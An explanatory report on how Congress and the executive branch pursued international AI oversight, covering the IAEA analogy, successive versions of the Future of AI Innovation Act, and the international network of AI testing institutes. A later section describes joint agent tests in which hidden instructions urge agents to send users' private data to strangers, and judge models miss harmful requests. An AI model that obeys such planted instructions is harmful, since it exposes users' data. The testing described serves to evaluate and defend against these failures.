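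The framework was an outline, not a bill, so no committee could vote on it. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which relied on a copy collected in September 2024.

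### What Congress did for the IAEA

Congress had once before helped create a body like the one the witnesses described. In 1957 the Senate consented to the IAEA's founding statute, which made the United States a member. Both chambers also passed a participation act, a law that set out how the country would take part. Members pay dues, so Congress has to keep appropriating money for the American share.

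Opponents of an AI agency would have a chance to stop it at each of these steps. The IAEA had the advantage of presidential support. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN in 1953, and the executive branch had spent years negotiating it by the time the Senate voted. The academic witnesses of 2023 asked legislators to support an agency for which no government had yet written a statute.

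A weaker AI body, such as Marcus's agency for coordinating policy or a panel like the one Coons described, could skip some of this, because a non-binding document might be enough to set it up. The case for following the whole 1957 route is strong only if the agency would have inspectors.

### What an AI inspector would have to check

Nuclear inspectors mainly track material. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium keeps accounts of how much it has, and inspectors check those accounts against their own measurements. This works because the material is physical, is hard to make, and gives off radiation that instruments can detect. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material, so inspectors know roughly how large a discrepancy matters.

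A global oversight body for AI would need something to regulate in place of plutonium. Senator Jon Ossoff raised a similar point in May 2023, when he said that any AI law would have to define what it regulated. Altman replied that the easiest approach was to require a licence for every model that used more than a set amount of computing power, though the threshold would have to change as researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the regulated models by what they can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

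Computing power is the closer match to nuclear material, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. But what a given number of chips can produce changes from year to year, while a kilogram of plutonium is no more explosive than it was in 1957. An agency that relied on computing power would have to keep revising its limit, and governments would argue over each revision. A model's abilities are closer to what people worry about, but to check them, inspectors would need to use the model and know which tests to run. Amodei had warned that the science of testing was in its infancy.

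Copying is a harder problem. An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium because the accounts no longer balance, but would find nothing missing after someone copied a model, because the original would still be there. Bengio told Blumenthal that training a large model might cost $100 million, but that once a company had made it public, other people could adapt it to a new purpose very cheaply. Amodei worried that criminals or a foreign state might steal a model. He explained that a developer who runs its own model can watch how people use it, change the model, or cut off a user, but loses these abilities once the model is out of its hands.

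The comparison works better for the training of the largest models. Amodei testified that AI production has bottlenecks, including chipmaking equipment, chips and the servers that hold finished models. Altman told Booker that only a few companies could build the most advanced models, which he thought had some benefit because there were fewer companies to watch closely. A global agency might therefore be able to check large training runs at a manageable number of sites, though it could do little about models that had already spread.

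Russell also recalled that the standard for nuclear power plants had originally allowed one major core accident in 10,000 years, then one in a million, and now one in 10 million. He attributed the improvement to real scientific understanding of materials and designs, and said the equivalent understanding of AI was only beginning. National regulators oversee reactor safety, whereas the IAEA's inspectors look for material that a country may have diverted to weapons. People who ask for an IAEA for AI often want one organization both to catch governments that cheat and to make sure that honest developers do not cause an accident. The second job needs the kind of engineering knowledge Russell was describing, which accounting for chips would not supply.

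Inspectors would also need access. The government makes nuclear plant operators let inspectors in, and Congress would have to compel the private companies that own the leading American AI models to do the same, because relying on goodwill looks unwise. Russell told Klobuchar that he had negotiated with a large social media platform for three years over access to data before the company decided that it did not want the collaboration. An OECD official told him that he was about the tenth person with the same story. Those researchers wanted data for studies and had no legal authority, but a foreign inspector would want something much more sensitive.

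### Objections to a global body

Welch prefers an American agency out of concern for sovereignty, a country's right to govern itself. If the United States writes its own rules first, Congress decides what they are. In an international negotiation, it might have to accept rules that other governments wanted. But Bengio argues for worldwide rules because someone in the United States could escape American rules by doing the dangerous work in another country.

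Both men could be right, and much depends on whether other governments would follow an American example. Altman thought they would have to, because of American influence over chips and companies. If so, Welch's sequence makes sense, and an international agency can later write down what most countries already do. But if a large country can build advanced AI without American chips, it need not follow, and the United States will have spent its time on rules that do not bind the competitor it worries about most.

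Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, questioned whether an agency could do the job at all. He told the May hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. He said government regulation had five failures for every success, and in Hendrix's transcript his examples include the IAEA and the FDA. He was talking about an American regulator, but an international one would probably have more trouble. It would compete for the same few experts, and its budget would depend on members who might not want it to scrutinize their own industries.

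A statement to one of Schumer's forums later in 2023 focused mainly on how uncertain the risk was. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar, of the technology policy think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that legislators could not tell which experts were right about the danger from very advanced AI. She accepted that an accident or deliberate misuse could in theory be catastrophic, and added a third possibility. An AI system that located a rival's nuclear forces could make it seem possible to destroy them in a first strike, making nuclear war more likely. She thought the most urgent need was to understand such threats better.

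Omaar compared the alarm with fears that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she wrote that halting physics research over such a possibility would have been a mistake. Blumenthal had used the history of physics to make the opposite point in July. Quoting Russell's written testimony, he recalled that Lord Rutherford, the nuclear physicist, had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

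Neither story can settle which of the two AI resembles. But the collider is a less reassuring comparison because physicists could use well-tested theory to predict what the machine would do, whereas Russell testified that the internal principles of large language models remained a mystery. That is a reason to worry more, but it also supports Omaar's view that research should come first, since inspectors have to know what they are looking for.

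Omaar was also not convinced by an IPCC for AI, which Coons had suggested. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had proposed such a panel in October 2023. Omaar agreed with critics who said that scientists understand the causes of climate change well, while research on AI safety is new, so a panel might arrive at a "brittle consensus" based on little evidence. She also noted the fear that its findings would become political. These are real weaknesses, but even without a consensus, a panel could help legislators by setting out where experts disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

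Omaar's own proposal was an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and develop tests for it. If anyone built such a system, the institute would alert the world, following a plan prepared in advance. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it.

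An institute like this would be much easier to set up than an agency like the IAEA, because it threatens nobody's sovereignty and needs no inspectors. But it depends on companies choosing to take part, and a company with a secret breakthrough or a government with a military project would have good reason to stay away. The thin science that made Omaar doubt the panel would also be a problem here, since researchers would first have to agree on what general intelligence is and how to test for it. The institute would also have no power to act on its own warnings. A warning that came only once the system existed would be too late by Bengio's standard, because he wanted governments to have rules and defences ready beforehand.

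## Bills for shared evaluation standards and joint research

Two of the scientists' smaller requests, shared evaluation standards and joint research, did appear in a bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024. Her co-sponsors were the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper. Most of the bill dealt with domestic AI policy. It would have authorized the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department already ran inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and created testing facilities with the national laboratories, prize competitions for researchers and new public datasets.

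In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads*, the sponsors presented the bill as a foundation for American leadership in a global race to develop AI. The bill's clauses on foreign partners were part of that plan.

### Cooperation in the first version

The clause closest to shared evaluation standards was in Section 101 of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, as introduced. It would have had the institute align its guidelines and benchmarks for capability evaluations and red-teaming with those of American allies. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws. With shared benchmarks, American and British testers could compare results, or accept each other's, without running every test twice. The institute would also have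 worked with allies on building test facilities and sharing data about vulnerabilities and incidents.

All of this was voluntary for companies. The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement powers. It offered developers of large models a chance to have them tested but required nobody in the testing programme to disclose information. Even if the institute and its allies had agreed on a common test for dangerous abilities, an American company could have released a model without putting it through the test.

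Section 111 directed the secretary of commerce, the secretary of state and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to "jointly seek to form an alliance or coalition" with like-minded governments. The coalition would have promoted common AI standards and cooperated on innovation, with advice from companies in the member countries. It would also have set up the channels governments need to apply AI safety standards consistently around the world, including agreements to share information where appropriate.

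The three officials only had to seek a coalition, so they could have complied even if they failed to form one. The executive branch would have objected to a firmer order on the grounds that Congress may not dictate the president's negotiations.

The section did not name any countries to include or exclude. The officials would have written "technology trust criteria" for membership, which had to support the World Trade Organization's (WTO) principles for making standards, such as transparency and consensus. Members had to be scientifically and technologically advanced, commit to open international standards, and have adequate safety standards and intellectual property protection. They also had to develop and coordinate export controls. China would have struggled to meet the export control condition, since the United States uses its own controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

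Section 112 would have required the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, to support research collaborations with one or more other countries. These had to suit the priorities of the NSF and of American researchers, and have the potential to benefit the prosperity, security, health or well-being of the United States. The NSF would have built on programmes it already ran, such as its National AI Research Institutes. Partner countries needed security measures and export controls to protect research, but they did not have to be like-minded. The section's stated purpose was innovation in AI research and development, and it did not mention safety.

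Neither section specified any funding. The NSF and the departments would have had to pay for the work from their general budgets or ask Congress for an appropriation. The institute could have accepted gifts, but not from foreign governments, so an allied government could not have donated to its testing work.

### What the committee changed

The Commerce Committee planned to consider the bill at a meeting in May 2024 but took it off the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). By late July, Cantwell was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, over which AI bills to take up and how to change them. An industry source told Axios that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the whole text of the Future of AI Innovation Act (*Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI*, 2024).

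Before the committee voted, Cantwell and Young, the bill's sponsors, drafted a Senate substitute that kept the institute but cut some of its duties. The institute would still have supported red-teaming, shared good practice and coordinated on test facilities with allies. It would no longer have aligned its evaluation guidelines and benchmarks with those of allies, or coordinated the sharing of incident data. The duties they cut were the bill's closest match to the scientists' request. Cantwell and Young may have been trying to win over Republicans, but the text alone doesn't show why.

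The substitute also changed section 111, giving the task of seeking a coalition to the head of NIST instead of two cabinet secretaries and a White House official. Rather than have members promote common standards, as in the first version, the coalition would support standards led by the private sector and encourage international standards organizations to adopt those developed in the United States. The substitute dropped the clause about applying safety standards consistently around the world, but still required a country to have adequate safety standards of its own to join. The sponsors also removed the NSF's separate duty to support joint research, keeping only one line, on collaboration that includes sharing data, expertise and resources, as one of the coalition's four purposes.

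On 31 July 2024 the committee approved the substitute, with further amendments, by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The text that the committee reported to the Senate in December includes a bar on China that was not in the substitute. One of the committee's amendments probably added it.

Under the bar, China could not join the coalition until the US trade representative found that it had met the commitments it made when it joined the WTO. Four senior officials would then have to report to Congress on why working with China served national security, the risk of losing technology, how they would handle human rights concerns, and whether they could continuously monitor China's commitments to the coalition. Congress would not have to approve the report.

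The condition on WTO commitments concerns trade and has little to do with AI. Even if China had tested its frontier models exactly as American scientists wished, it would have remained ineligible until it satisfied the trade representative. It would also have had to meet the conditions on export controls and intellectual property.

The monitoring clause is more relevant to what the scientists wanted. None of the 2023 witnesses explained how countries would check on each other, and this clause is the only part of the coalition section that addresses verification. But it applies only to China, and it calls for officials to assess whether monitoring is possible without specifying a method. The section has no similar clause for an ally that agrees to a standard and then ignores it.

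The bar applied only to the coalition, so the president could still have talked to China about AI elsewhere. The section also did not stop companies or individuals from taking part in international standards bodies that might include Chinese members.

The committee tightened a separate clause on public datasets. The April text and the July substitute would have limited data sharing with countries whose conduct harmed American security or foreign policy, while the reported version prohibited it.

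The committee's announcement of the vote, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, described an alliance of "like-minded democracies", but the bill refers only to like-minded governments. The announcement did not mention the bar on China.

### Why it never became law

Cruz objected mainly to the institute, complaining that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". President Biden had given NIST new work on AI in a 2023 executive order. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Cruz offered several amendments to weaken the order and that all of them failed. He also sought more oversight of international agreements on AI, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024).

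More than 45 technology companies, industry groups and AI safety advocates had urged the committee to pass the bill. By December it had nine sponsors, according to the Senate's record of the reported bill. Four were Republicans, and one of the Democrats was Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader had the most say over the Senate's schedule.

The sponsors had hoped to attach the bill to one that Congress had to pass. It was left out of that year's NDAA amid resistance from Cruz and a few other Republican senators, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* shows that Cantwell formally reported it to the full Senate on 18 December and that it went onto the calendar as number 725. The Senate had not voted on it when the 118th Congress ended 16 days later, so it lapsed.

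The reported objections were mostly to an American agency and a Democratic president's order, so the bill's failure is only weak evidence that senators opposed cooperation with allies. Some Republicans still resisted the bill even though it excluded China, the partner that worried them most.

The bill's failure mattered less at first because the institute and its foreign contacts did not depend on the bill. The executive branch launched the international network without it in 2024. But a law would have made the institute harder to change. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI, a change Axios described as part of a move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth. If the bill had passed, the old name would have been in statute, and Lutnick would have needed Congress to change it.

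### The version of February 2026

Young reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026 as S. 3952, with Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper as co-sponsors. The bill now had a Republican lead sponsor, and Republicans controlled the Senate. In *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, Young's office said the new text reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute.

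Like the 2024 substitute, the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would have CAISI support red-teaming, share good practice and coordinate on test facilities with allies, but would not restore the duty to align benchmarks. CAISI would still work with foreign counterparts on "research and testing of standards", whereas the April 2024 text listed research, evaluation, testing and standards separately. Read literally, the newer wording covers testing the standards, not the models, though it would probably still allow CAISI to compare model evaluations with a British counterpart.

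The sponsors still barred China and gave the coalition three more tasks. It would promote approaches to AI governance that help innovation and "counter influence from foreign adversaries". Its members would identify good cybersecurity practices for AI models. They would also share information on protecting technology from adversaries, including in basic research and higher education.

| | Introduced, April 2024 | Reported, December 2024 | Reintroduced, February 2026 |
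|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks the coalition | Secretaries of commerce and state, and the White House science office | The head of NIST | The head of NIST |
| Standards | Common standards, including consistent use of safety standards | Private-sector-led standards; wider use of American ones abroad | The same, plus countering adversaries' influence |
| Joint research | A separate duty for the NSF | One of the coalition's four purposes | One of the coalition's six purposes |
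| China | No mention by name | Ineligible until it meets its WTO commitments | Ineligible until it meets its WTO commitments |
| Money for the international work | No sum | No sum | No sum |

The cybersecurity clause is the addition closest to the scientists' concerns, since Bengio had wanted tight security at his proposed laboratories. Allies can also share good practice in preventing theft without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. However, the clause on protecting technology could hinder joint research if universities respond by avoiding foreign partners.

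The American effort still lacked money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads*, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said the UK AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart. He supported the bill for the authority it would give CAISI. But authority alone would not close that gap, and an American office that small would have trouble doing its share of joint testing.

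Omaar, who had doubted in 2023 that the world needed an IAEA for AI, also urged Congress to pass the new bill, praising its voluntary standards, public data and research. This fits her earlier position, because the bill would pay for learning more about AI without giving an international body power over the companies. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the alliances and what he called "a clear line against influence by foreign adversaries".

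The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day Young introduced it, according to the bill's official record. Cruz now chairs that committee. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by early January 2027. A third attempt might go better if Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, becomes chair in the new Congress. She could then schedule the bill, though it would still need Republican votes on the floor and the president's signature.

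### The clauses beside the scientists' requests

Bengio had asked for a minimum standard that every country would apply and national regulators would enforce. The bill's coalition also works on standards, but with a chosen group of governments and no enforcement. Its supporters could reasonably answer that agreement has to start somewhere. Bengio expected commercial pressure to bring reluctant countries along, and a group of rich countries with one standard would be well placed to apply that pressure. But a voluntary standard makes this difficult, because a government can hardly exclude foreign AI products for failing a test that is optional for its own companies.

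Bengio also proposed a different starting point from the bill's. His clearest account of the order is in *NAIAC written statement* (Bengio, 2023), prepared for the AI Futures working group of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the government. He wrote that "the immediate and primary action should be to engage in discussions with China". The US and Chinese governments would agree on principles for managing and monitoring the risks, including a procedure for revising those principles as research advanced. He also wanted each to promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilize the other's government or economy. He thought this agreement would make it easier to bring in the G7 and other important countries, whether like-minded or not, and then the rest of the world through bodies such as the UN and the OECD.

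S. 4178 began with like-minded countries and, after the committee's changes, excluded China, which Bengio wanted to approach first. A president could in theory have built the bill's coalition while holding separate talks with China, but the bill would have committed officials only to the coalition. The 2026 version adds the task of countering adversaries' influence, which might make talks with China harder.

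Bengio's proposal and the coalition also differ in their treatment of poorer countries. Bengio wanted governments without advanced AI to pass their own laws and accept international monitoring, and suggested offering them a share of the benefits of AI as an incentive. The coalition's members must have a high level of scientific and technological advancement. The text reported in 2024 adds only that the section does not limit "separate engagement with emerging economies".

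Russell's modest request for common labels on AI-generated content fared better than most. The April 2024 text, the substitute and the 2026 bill all task the institute with developing voluntary guidelines for detecting and labelling such content. The coalition could then promote those guidelines abroad. Labels suit an international coalition because companies have commercial reasons to want a single system and governments don't have to admit inspectors.

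The bill's provisions on joint research differ from the scientists' proposals mainly in purpose. The scientists wanted countries to work together to make AI safe or to defend against unsafe AI, while the bill's clauses are about innovation. A professor with an idea for controlling AI systems could have applied for money under section 112, but the section gave the NSF no reason to prefer that professor to one working on faster chips. Bengio had asked the advisory committee for more funding for academic laboratories specifically to study safety and governance.

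The bill's choice of partners is harder to judge because the scientists disagreed about who should take part. Russell wanted a research network open to every country, while the bill calls for a coalition of like-minded governments. Bengio proposed a network of democracies to develop secret countermeasures, so its membership would be much like the bill's. But he wanted the network's laboratories to do classified work and coordinate closely with national security agencies, and the bill's research clauses provide for neither.

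A separate House bill, the *International Artificial Intelligence Research Partnership Act of 2024* (H.R. 8700), dealt only with research. It would have established international partnerships in AI research. Its stated aim, like that of section 112, did not mention safety.

### Where the research clause came from

The sponsors wrote in April 2024 that the research collaboration was "based on a NAIAC recommendation", and did not credit Bengio or any other academic witness with the clause. An earlier law by Cantwell and Young had created NAIAC, an advisory committee whose members the secretary of commerce appoints. Bengio had written to one of the committee's working groups, but the dates make it unlikely that his ideas reached the bill that way.

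The committee's first report, NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), is from May 2023. The government announced it on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). It came out before both Bengio's Senate testimony on 25 July and the statement he wrote for the working group's meeting on 3 August.

The report's proposal for a "U.S.-based Multilateral AI Research Institute", listed in JD Supra's *How can the US do better with AI*, is an obvious candidate for the recommendation the sponsors had in mind. The NSF and the State Department would set up the institute. Section 112 gave the NSF a similar job but dropped the institute and the State Department's role. The report also advised deepening international alliances and promoting NIST's AI risk management framework abroad, which resembles the standards coalition.

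The sponsors did not say which recommendation they meant, and the committee kept making new ones. NIST's *NAIAC Document Archive* (2025) lists one on emerging economies from August 2023 and one on institutions to support safer AI systems from October 2023. Bengio's statement could have contributed to later recommendations like these, but the research institute is still the better match. The committee had proposed the institute before he wrote, so his statement cannot have prompted it.

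However, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues for the proposed multilateral institute. One of the paper's contributors had worked on the original recommendation to create it.

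## Congress and the international network of AI safety institutes

While the Senate was considering the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Biden administration built its own coalition, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in which government offices test AI models and compare their methods. Congress never voted on whether the United States should join. The network is the closest existing equivalent to the shared evaluation standards that Bengio asked for in 2023, but it has no power over companies, and its members have not agreed on any test that a model must pass.

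### How the network began and changed

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed the summit's statement on AI safety science and were possible members. But in September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave the last place to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists the other founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the 2023 Bletchley Park summit but did not join the network, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* reported.

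This membership resembles the coalition in the Senate bill, which was also for friendly governments. But the bill required members to be scientifically and technologically advanced, a condition Kenya might not have met.

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's three subjects as the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. In a fact sheet on the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the results of a first joint test and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

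The network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has the same ten members, and the United Kingdom coordinates it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also presents public trust as a way to get more people to use AI, whereas the founding statement described a new phase of cooperation on AI safety.

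The American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name earlier in 2025. The British announcement doesn't mention this, so it is unclear whether the network's new name was a concession to Washington. The network's work changed less than its name because members had been comparing ways of measuring models since their first test.

### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the test as a proof of concept. The three institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so they used public question sets that were already too easy to show differences between the best models.

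On school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, against 96.4 percent for the Americans and 94.8 percent for the British. The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number from the text differently. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

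The three teams also got different scores on a reading test, though not because of an error. The model scored 82.7 for the American team, which told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If governments had agreed on a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test. Bengio's minimum standard would have this problem unless national regulators also agreed on how to run the test.

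*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The results came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks into President Trump's second term, as the Paris summit was opening. The United States refused to sign the summit's statement. The institutes probably planned the exercise before Trump took office, so the American absence may not have been his administration's decision.

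### The third joint test, step by step

The newest exercise with a published report took place in July 2025, and all the members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested AI agents, which are models that can carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a file reader or an email program. The exercise had two parts, and the report identifies the models only by letters.

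Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes first collected 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets, with ten new ones from Kenya. Some were direct requests for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which the agent would come across a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to post tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agent could not do real damage.

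The institutes then translated the tasks and tools from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran two models on all of them, a large closed model (A) and a smaller open one (B). Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. People at the institutes then judged the same records, with the judging models' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing them.

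According to human reviewers, Model A passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and Model B about 23 percent. These figures reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. The institutes tested each model in each language only once.

The judging models were less reliable than people. They disagreed with the human verdict on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judging models classed the request as harmless. An institute that used a model as the judge to save money would therefore tend to overestimate how safe agents are.

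The Canadian institute, which handled Farsi, noticed that Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The agents often failed to get the tools to work in Farsi, so they left harmful tasks half done without being any more careful. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. A team without Farsi speakers could easily have reported that the models were safer in Farsi, which is a good practical reason to test with other countries.

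The British institute led the second part, on cyberattacks. Its staff, the EU's AI Office and the Australians gave two open models (E and F) security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hard puzzles, and an easier set of 79. The version of Cybench came from CAISI, but the others could use it without American help because CAISI had published the code.

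The three teams began with identical settings to check that their equipment was consistent. Each then changed different settings, such as the randomness of the model's output, the length of text it could produce or the tools it could use. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. With standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of its attempts at the easier puzzles and 10.5 percent at the harder ones, and Model F in 56.5 and 8.2 percent. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the text limit produced almost no improvement, and an agent that lost one tool could usually work without it.

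Faults in the tests mattered more. In the easier set, the researchers found signs of a technical fault in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, and that error alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Errors like this make a model look less capable than it is. For a government testing whether a model is dangerous, underestimating its abilities is worse than overestimating them.

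Because the institutes divided the work, the report has no comparison of British and Australian scores like the one from 2024. The disagreements were between the people judging the agents, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some judges also marked nearly every task as a pass or a fail, while others were quicker to say that neither applied.

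The participants agreed that testers should decide what counts as a pass in ambiguous cases before they start, and report results separately for each kind of risk. They also agreed that testers should try out settings on a few tasks first, allow the model enough text that allowing more would not improve its results, and check that every task can be solved. The advice on settings should be read with caution because the report is inconsistent about which model did worse with more randomness. It is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the summary of findings.

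All of this work is about method, and Seah and colleagues state that the scores were not the main point. The participants did not agree on what a developer should do if its agent fails, and they were still far from the mandatory rules Bengio wanted.

### What Congress paid for

CAISI, the American member of the network, is part of NIST, so its money comes through the yearly appropriation for the Commerce Department and related agencies. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), this law is Division A of Public Law 119-74 (House Science Committee, 2026). Such a law comes with an explanatory statement that sets out how Congress expects agencies to divide the money. The statement isn't law, but agencies normally follow it.

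The 2026 statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to" $10 million to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, the Commerce Department could have spent much less on CAISI and still done what the statement asked. Both sums are for NIST's AI work and CAISI, so the network's share depends on how much staff time CAISI gives it.

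Appropriations for NIST's main research account rose by $392 million from 2025 to 2026, but funding for its laboratory programmes fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). Projects that members of Congress chose received $405.3 million, which accounts for more than the whole increase.

For fiscal year 2027, President Trump asked Congress to raise the budget of CAISI, which tests AI, from $11 million to $28 million, while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole to less than $730 million. NIST gives the aims as faster AI innovation, "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors. The second aim involves some international work, but it means selling American AI abroad. Joint testing could serve that aim if foreign buyers trusted the results.

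The House Appropriations Committee reported its own bill for 2027, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on 15 May 2026. According to NIST's figures, the bill would also give the laboratories less than $730 million. Money for a larger CAISI would therefore have to come partly from NIST's other research, which also has defenders in Congress.

The sums for CAISI are small for an office that is supposed to examine the most advanced models and work with nine foreign partners. The gap in staff and funding that Lekas described may partly explain why Britain led or helped to lead the two exercises that the United States did not join. It can't be the whole reason, because Kenya's institute took part in both.

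### An office that Congress did not create

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename the US AI Safety Institute and shift its focus to innovation without a vote in Congress, because his department had created it under existing powers and no law specified its name or purpose.

Congress's explanatory statement for 2026 used the new name and offered money for the renamed office. Congress could have objected instead, for example by forbidding the department to spend anything on the change. This doesn't prove that most members approved of the new direction, since a spending law covers many programmes and few members would vote against it over $10 million. But the statement did give CAISI some recognition from Congress, which makes the office a little harder to close quietly.

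A Democratic commerce secretary could change the office back just as easily. A secretary could also stop sending people to the network's meetings, because no treaty or statute obliges the United States to stay in the network. Foreign institutes planning joint work therefore have a reason not to depend on the Americans for anything they cannot replace.

### Senator Cruz's letter

On 21 November 2024, the date on the network's mission statement, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy. He made the letter public on 2 December.

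According to the press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organizations had broken the law. The letter itself (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) is narrower. In it, Cruz refers to his own investigation and asks the department for documents by 12 December.

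He argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit research organization, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. GovAI had commented on proposed AI policies, spoken at one of Schumer's forums and lobbied officials in Washington. It was also about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute, starting on the day the network's first meeting ended.

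These facts support the claim that GovAI is foreign and takes part in American politics. They are weaker evidence that GovAI works for the British government, because Cruz cites joint research and a joint conference but no instructions or payments from the government. He adds that a NIST draft on the misuse of AI cites GovAI several times, but the citations don't show who controlled the draft. He also calls the British institute a regulator, though it tests models and cannot make rules for companies.

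Cruz's broader complaint was that European governments were using AI safety to bring in censorship. He accused Bengio, who had warned of "epidemics of automated fake news", and others of exaggerating in order to control information. Bengio's evidence to the Senate in 2023 had been mainly about AI systems that escape human control, which Cruz doesn't discuss in the letter. The censorship charge also doesn't fit the network's joint tests very well. In the first one, the model did school mathematics, answered reading questions and took a test in 14 languages, none of which involved judging what people may say online.

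Cruz's complaint about Congress was stronger. He wrote that the administration was coordinating AI policy with Britain and the EU without explicit direction from Congress. In April 2024 the American and British institutes had signed a memorandum to align their approaches to evaluating models, and according to Cruz the administration had not given Congress a copy. Such an arrangement may not need congressional approval, but legislators have good reason to read the terms of work they fund. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given some of that direction, but Cruz had tried to replace its entire text four months earlier.

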